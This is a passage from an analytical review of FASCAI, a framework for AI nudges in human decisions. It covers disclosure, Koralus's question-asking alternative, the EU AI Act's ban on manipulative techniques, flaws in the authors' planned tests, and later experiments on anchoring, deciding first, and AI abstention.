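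Ganapini also said in the interview that nudging is "a little bit autonomy-undermining" because it prompts people unconsciously, though it doesn't force them. This agrees with the 2023 paper's view of System 1 nudges. She said she was agnostic about what protections adults should have. She saw nothing necessarily bad in a technique that got her to eat healthier food or go to the gym, and doubted that anyone could regulate every influence on people's choices.

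### Telling people about the nudge

One protection she proposed in the interview is a sign or pop-up telling people that the system is nudging them and how. The audit framework similarly proposes red lights or other alerts on the screen, and notices for parents.

Disclosing FASCAI's System 2 and metacognitive nudges would do little to weaken them. A person who knows that the machine is holding back its recommendation so that they think first can still do so. Disclosure could weaken the System 1 nudge more, because it relies on a pull that people might resist if they knew about it.

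If disclosure weakened the anchoring, the objection would no longer apply, but the nudge would lose much of its effect and become ordinary advice. If the anchoring stayed just as strong, the nudge would still not be manipulation on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, because disclosure would have made it overt. It could still be a prod on Saghai's definition, because knowing about a pressure doesn't always make it easy to resist. Only an experiment could show which of these happens, and the result may vary with the task.

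The wording of the notice also matters. Susser and coauthors argue that people need to know who is influencing them, by what means and why, and that a standard notice will probably tell them too little or too much. A useful FASCAI notice might explain that the employer shows the recommendation first on these cases because the machine has usually done better on them, and that people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Staff could read this once in training, with a reminder and an off switch on the screen. This seems better than a pop-up on every case, which people would soon ignore.

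### Koralus's alternative

Koralus (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, raises a broader objection in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*. He expects people to need AI agents to cope with the growing number of choices they face. Without help, they may lose agency, the ability to act effectively, which he distinguishes from autonomy. But if the agents nudge them, they may lose autonomy, because someone else's priorities will increasingly determine where they end up.

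Koralus thinks personalisation makes this worse. If one person sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience on which to base a public argument about the policy. At the extreme, they would share only a general notice that their AI may contain nudges, which he considers as useless as a cookie banner. He also worries that nudges hinder learning, because every nudge relies on a model of how the world works, and people who follow it get fewer chances to discover that the model is out of date.

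Koralus's alternative is an agent that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. It would raise the questions that matter to a decision and help the user reach a view that would hold up under them, without trying to persuade the user of its own view. He calls such a stable judgment "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. If a question helps someone reach this state, the resulting view is their own, no matter who asked the question. Koralus also wants users to control their agents and keep their deliberations private.

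Questions can also manipulate people, as he recognises. Someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from a nearby restaurant, a choice they would stand by on reflection. If the app asks whether they have seen today's most popular dish, they may switch for fear of missing out. In FASCAI's shopping example, the machine suggests Fuji apples to someone who chose Gala, which could work the same way. Prompting people to reconsider helps their autonomy only if it raises something they would care about on reflection.

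Koralus's argument is strongest against centrally controlled nudging that reaches into many areas of life. It has much less force against FASCAI in a single workplace, although his point about learning still applies to its System 1 nudges and to the cases where the machine decides alone. The System 2 and metacognitive nudges are closer to what he wants, but they offer the person an answer, whereas his tutor would ask questions.

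Koralus's alternative also has drawbacks. A tutor's questions take time, which an insurance reviewer with hundreds of claims may not have. Someone must also decide which questions are worth asking. Koralus accepts that this can never be fully settled, and that a tutor's own view guides which questions it asks. The tutor would therefore still influence people, though more gently and in a way that is easier to examine.

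### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers a technique only if it has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

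*Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions "nudging" people into decisions in a way that subverts their autonomy. It counts sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests as significant harm. It adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

FASCAI's System 2 and metacognitive nudges would be very unlikely to fall under the ban if the machine reports its findings honestly. An undisclosed System 1 nudge might count as a purposefully manipulative technique, but in most uses it probably wouldn't cause significant harm, particularly if the machine is more accurate than the person. The risk would be greater if a hospital or lender used hidden anchoring to promote unreliable recommendations. Good intentions might not be a defence, since the ban can apply without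 any intention to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

The harm condition makes the legal test narrower than the philosophical one. A hidden nudge that reliably improved people's decisions could be lawful under Article 5 and still count as manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

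## What the authors planned to test and what later experiments show

Ganapini and her coauthors end their paper with seven research questions, which they hope to work on with researchers from many fields. They sketch tests for only three of the questions.

| Topic | Research questions | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 1. Do AI nudges produce a significant anchoring effect? 2. Is it comparable to the effect of human nudges? | None described |
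| Acceptance | 3. Do people accept AI nudges as a way of working with a machine? 4. Do they accept System 1 nudges more or less than System 2 nudges? | None described |
| Decision quality | 5. Are FASCAI's decisions better than those of the person or the AI alone? | Compare FASCAI's decisions with those the person and the machine make separately |
| Learning | 6. Do people learn more over time with FASCAI than by deciding alone? | Test people alone before they use FASCAI and again after several runs |
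| Agency | 7. Does FASCAI preserve human agency? | Check whether people deviate from System 1 and System 2 nudges |

If AI nudges anchor people about as strongly as human nudges do, Ganapini and colleagues think they could safely apply the large body of research on human nudging to AI. This seems optimistic, because two effects can be equally strong on average and still depend on different things, such as how much a person trusts machines.

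The questions about acceptance are ambiguous because accepting a nudge could mean following the recommendation or approving of being nudged. Someone might follow an early recommendation but object after learning why it came early. Sunstein's survey measured approval, whereas experiments on AI advice usually measure whether people follow it. None of the seven questions is specifically about the metacognitive nudge.

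### Weaknesses in the planned tests

The planned test of learning has no comparison group, although the research question is whether people learn more with FASCAI than they would by deciding alone. People usually get better at a task by practising it, with or without a machine. Suppose that insurance reviewers judge 70% of claims correctly before using FASCAI and 78% after a month with it. If colleagues who practised alone went from 70% to 80%, FASCAI slowed the reviewers' learning, but their 8-point gain would still count as a success under the planned test.

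FASCAI could make better decisions than either the person or the machine just by choosing well whose answer to use, as in the earlier insurance example. To show that the nudges help, researchers would also have to compare FASCAI with a version of the controller that only picks who decides.

Counting how often people deviate from a machine's recommendation is a poor measure of their agency, because they can freely agree with it. Suppose 90% of people accept a recommendation they see first, so the deviation rate is 10%. If 88% would have chosen the same option alone, the nudge changed very little. If only 60% would have, it changed about three decisions in ten. Researchers could tell these cases apart by including a group that decides without seeing the recommendation.

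Rastogi and colleagues add that agreement with the AI measures anchoring only on tasks where people have reason to choose a different answer. They created such tasks by reversing some correct AI predictions before showing them to participants. A test of agency could use the same method to check whether people reject recommendations they know enough to recognize as wrong.

A more basic problem is that the questions about anchoring and agency conflict. The System 1 nudge succeeds when few people depart from the recommendation, but the same result would score poorly on agency. The authors could reply that FASCAI should preserve agency across all decisions rather than within each one, but they would then need to measure agency for the whole system.

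### The authors' own later experiments

In 2023 the authors wrote that they were designing tests for their questions and planned to combine FASCAI with SOFAI. Two articles from 2025 report experiments on SOFAI, but these test fast and slow solvers inside a machine, not the nudging of people. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, had SOFAI find routes through ten simulated grids with penalties for certain squares and moves. With one version of the fast solver, SOFAI scored −156 on average, compared with −208 for the slow solver alone and −622 for the fast one, and it took less than half the slow solver's time. Fabiano and colleagues, who include nine of the ten FASCAI authors, also tested SOFAI on planning problems. One version solved 84% of them, compared with 76% for its slow planner and 71% for its fast one. These results support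 having a separate component that chooses between solvers, but they provide little evidence about FASCAI, because a solver can't become anchored to a recommendation or lose a skill by relying on one.

Other researchers have run experiments that come closer to FASCAI's nudges, though none of those below tests the controller or its allocation table.

### Does seeing the AI's view first anchor people?

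The System 1 nudge is based on an earlier experiment on time and anchoring by Rastogi and colleagues, who gave 47 people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a course. When the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to make it wrong, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. Everyone saw the AI's prediction before deciding, so the experiment measured the effect of time but not the effect of when the AI's prediction was shown.

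In a follow-up experiment, people got more time when the AI's confidence was low, an approach similar to that of FASCAI's controller. The extra time helped them reject wrong predictions made with low confidence, but the human-AI team's overall accuracy was roughly the same as with simpler ways of allocating time.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied whether people saw an AI summary of customer reviews before or after seeing some of the reviews. They showed 278 people the descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Half then saw the summary followed by four of the reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The summaries and reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted. After each step, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, both on five-point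 scales.

AI summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.50 points more when they came before the reviews, and their intention to buy by 0.44 points more. These averages conceal a large difference between good and bad news. The published estimates imply the following shifts in attitude towards the AI summary, for someone with an average prior rating:

| AI summary | Shown before reviews | Shown after reviews |
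|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Most of the order effect therefore comes from negative summaries. This may be because sellers' descriptions had already given people a good opinion of the products, so a positive summary could raise it only slightly.

User reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary. So an early AI summary influenced people but didn't stop them from changing their minds when they read the reviews. This is some evidence on the authors' second question, although reviews by strangers aren't nudges.

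Participants also seem to have underestimated the AI's influence. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary moved them more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and their measure is indirect, since people can be influenced by something they consider unhelpful. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people would notice a System 1 nudge working on them.

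Showing the summary first resembles a System 1 nudge, but an important mismatch is that participants had already formed a view by rating the product from its description. The summary also described what customers thought rather than recommending a choice. Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. Someone who has just read the reviews learns less from a summary of them, so it would be reasonable for them to change their view less.

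### Does deciding first improve the decision?

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested whether people use AI better if they first try to answer alone. Their 130 participants worked on two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

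The researchers compared three groups:

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33% |
| AI available from the start | 41 | 49% |
| Answer first, then AI available | 39 | 67% |

The people who answered first got 38% right before they could use the AI, about the same as the group without AI. Their final score was 18 percentage points higher than that of people who had AI from the start, but the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval about 2 to 34 points).

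This result supports the System 2 nudge less strongly than it seems to. Only the people who answered first had two attempts at each puzzle. A second attempt can help even without AI, and the study had no group that answered twice alone. The AI was also always right, so anyone who followed it did well. In real use, deciding first should also help people reject bad advice, but this experiment couldn't test that.

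People who answered first used the AI more often, which suggests a simpler explanation than deeper thought. Participants saw the AI's help only if they clicked on one of three prepared questions. The 41 people who had AI from the start clicked 26 times, so at least 15 never consulted it. The 39 people who answered first clicked 52 times. Trying a puzzle may have made them more aware that they needed help, and the help then gave them the answer. Hussein Keke and colleagues didn't measure deliberation directly, so they can't tell whether people carefully compared their own answer with the AI's or simply adopted the AI's.

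Because the AI's help was optional, the procedure falls between FASCAI's System 2 and metacognitive nudges. But unlike a metacognitive nudge, it gave participants no information about the AI's confidence or track record. The group with AI from the start didn't receive a System 1 nudge, because they saw no recommendation until they asked for one. The study therefore can't establish whether showing advice late works better than showing it early.

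### Does optional advice help, and does the benefit last?

A much larger trial comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit". For BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the team recruited 3,793 adults in the UK and the US that August and gave them scenarios designed to produce common biases. Some could consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini, a large language model (LLM). BIT assigned people at random to four groups:

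- **No LLM:** participants answered without help.
- **Click for LLM:** participants could chat with the AI if they wished.
- **Shown LLM:** participants had to send the AI at least one message before answering.
- **Reflective LLM:** participants also had to send a message, but the AI had instructions to prompt reflection and not give answers.

The report's summary describes the Shown LLM group differently, as people who saw AI advice by default. The description here follows the detailed methods.

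One scenario tested the sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent sways a decision it shouldn't affect. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available for free. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid $300 than when they had paid $30. In the Shown LLM group, the gap was 16 points.

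Another scenario tested outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver chose a route that ran late 11% of the time over one that ran late 15% of the time. More participants switched to the worse route for the next trip when bad luck had made the passenger miss a flight than when the driver had good luck. The gap was 32 points without AI and 10 points in the Shown LLM group.

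The AI didn't always help. When BIT added a pointless option to a list of magazine subscriptions, the option swayed people who had to consult the AI more than people without AI. The AI could identify the option as a marketing trick and still recommend the subscription it was meant to sell. Better decisions in FASCAI would therefore depend on the quality of the AI's recommendations as well as their timing.

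BIT also tested anchoring, but its result doesn't answer the authors' first question, because the anchor was a random number and the AI reduced its influence. Participants considered either 100 or 50,000, which BIT told them was random, before estimating how many babies are born in the US each day. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 in the Shown LLM group. Participants in that group may have adopted the AI's figure, which would mean they replaced the random anchor with a better one.

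The Reflective LLM group's results are relevant to Koralus's proposal for AI that asks questions as a philosophy tutor would. The group's sunk-cost gap didn't differ significantly from that of the group without AI, and it showed more outcome bias than the Shown LLM group. But it gave more consistent answers to a pair of moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Questions may be more useful for clarifying people's values than for correcting a mistake with a known answer.

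To see whether the benefit lasted, BIT removed the AI and gave everyone two new scenarios, one about gym memberships and one about a cinema ticket. It found no significant differences between the groups. This follow-up had the comparison group that the planned FASCAI test lacks, but it took place only minutes after people had used the AI. The results show no sign of quick learning and are weak evidence about whether months of work with FASCAI would improve someone's skills.

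Uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 83% of those who could click for help, 70% in the Shown LLM group and 65% in the Reflective LLM group. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more open to AI. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who left. The dropout may partly reflect how willing people were to accept the AI, although the groups that had to use it also had to wait for its replies and took several minutes longer.

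Click for LLM resembles the metacognitive nudge because people had to decide whether they wanted help. But they made no initial decision and saw no information about the AI's confidence. Shown LLM is closer to the System 1 nudge because advice came before the answer, but people had to ask for the advice and could hold a conversation, which takes more thought than glancing at a recommendation. No group in the trial received anything like a System 2 nudge.

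### What happens when the machine sometimes stays silent?

In FASCAI, the machine leaves some decisions to the person. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how withholding advice affects people's willingness to take it later. They analysed responses from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's message and could change their answer, as with a System 2 nudge. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two of the middle four.

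The researchers then compared how often people took the AI's advice on the last two decisions, where both groups received it:

| Participants | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially skilled | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The skilled group is the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Silence made them more receptive, and the difference between their response and everyone else's was statistically significant. The small drop among other participants was not significant in the main analysis.

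Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised. It rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when the AI was sometimes silent, so silence may have kept experts from tiring of advice. Experts also reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, and Wolczynski and colleagues propose this as the reason. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, much less than the 15-point gap in the table, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

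For FASCAI, this is a modest argument for letting competent people decide some cases alone. It also suggests that the controller's choice on one problem can affect how people respond to the next, which the allocation table ignores. But accepting more advice was harmless in this experiment because the AI was always right. With a less reliable AI, it could lead to more mistakes.

The silences also differed from those in FASCAI. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise when it judged its input useful, but they chose the silent cases at random rather than by confidence or past performance. The group that always received advice was also sometimes told to switch from one good option to another equally good one, in cases where the other group received no advice. The researchers found no sign that this extra disagreement caused the result, but it makes the effect of the silences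 harder to isolate.

The effect depended on how skilled participants thought they were. The researchers found no such pattern when they used participants' actual accuracy instead. FASCAI's controller uses past performance, so it might withhold advice from an accurate but unsure person who wants it, and keep advising a less accurate person who is growing tired of it.
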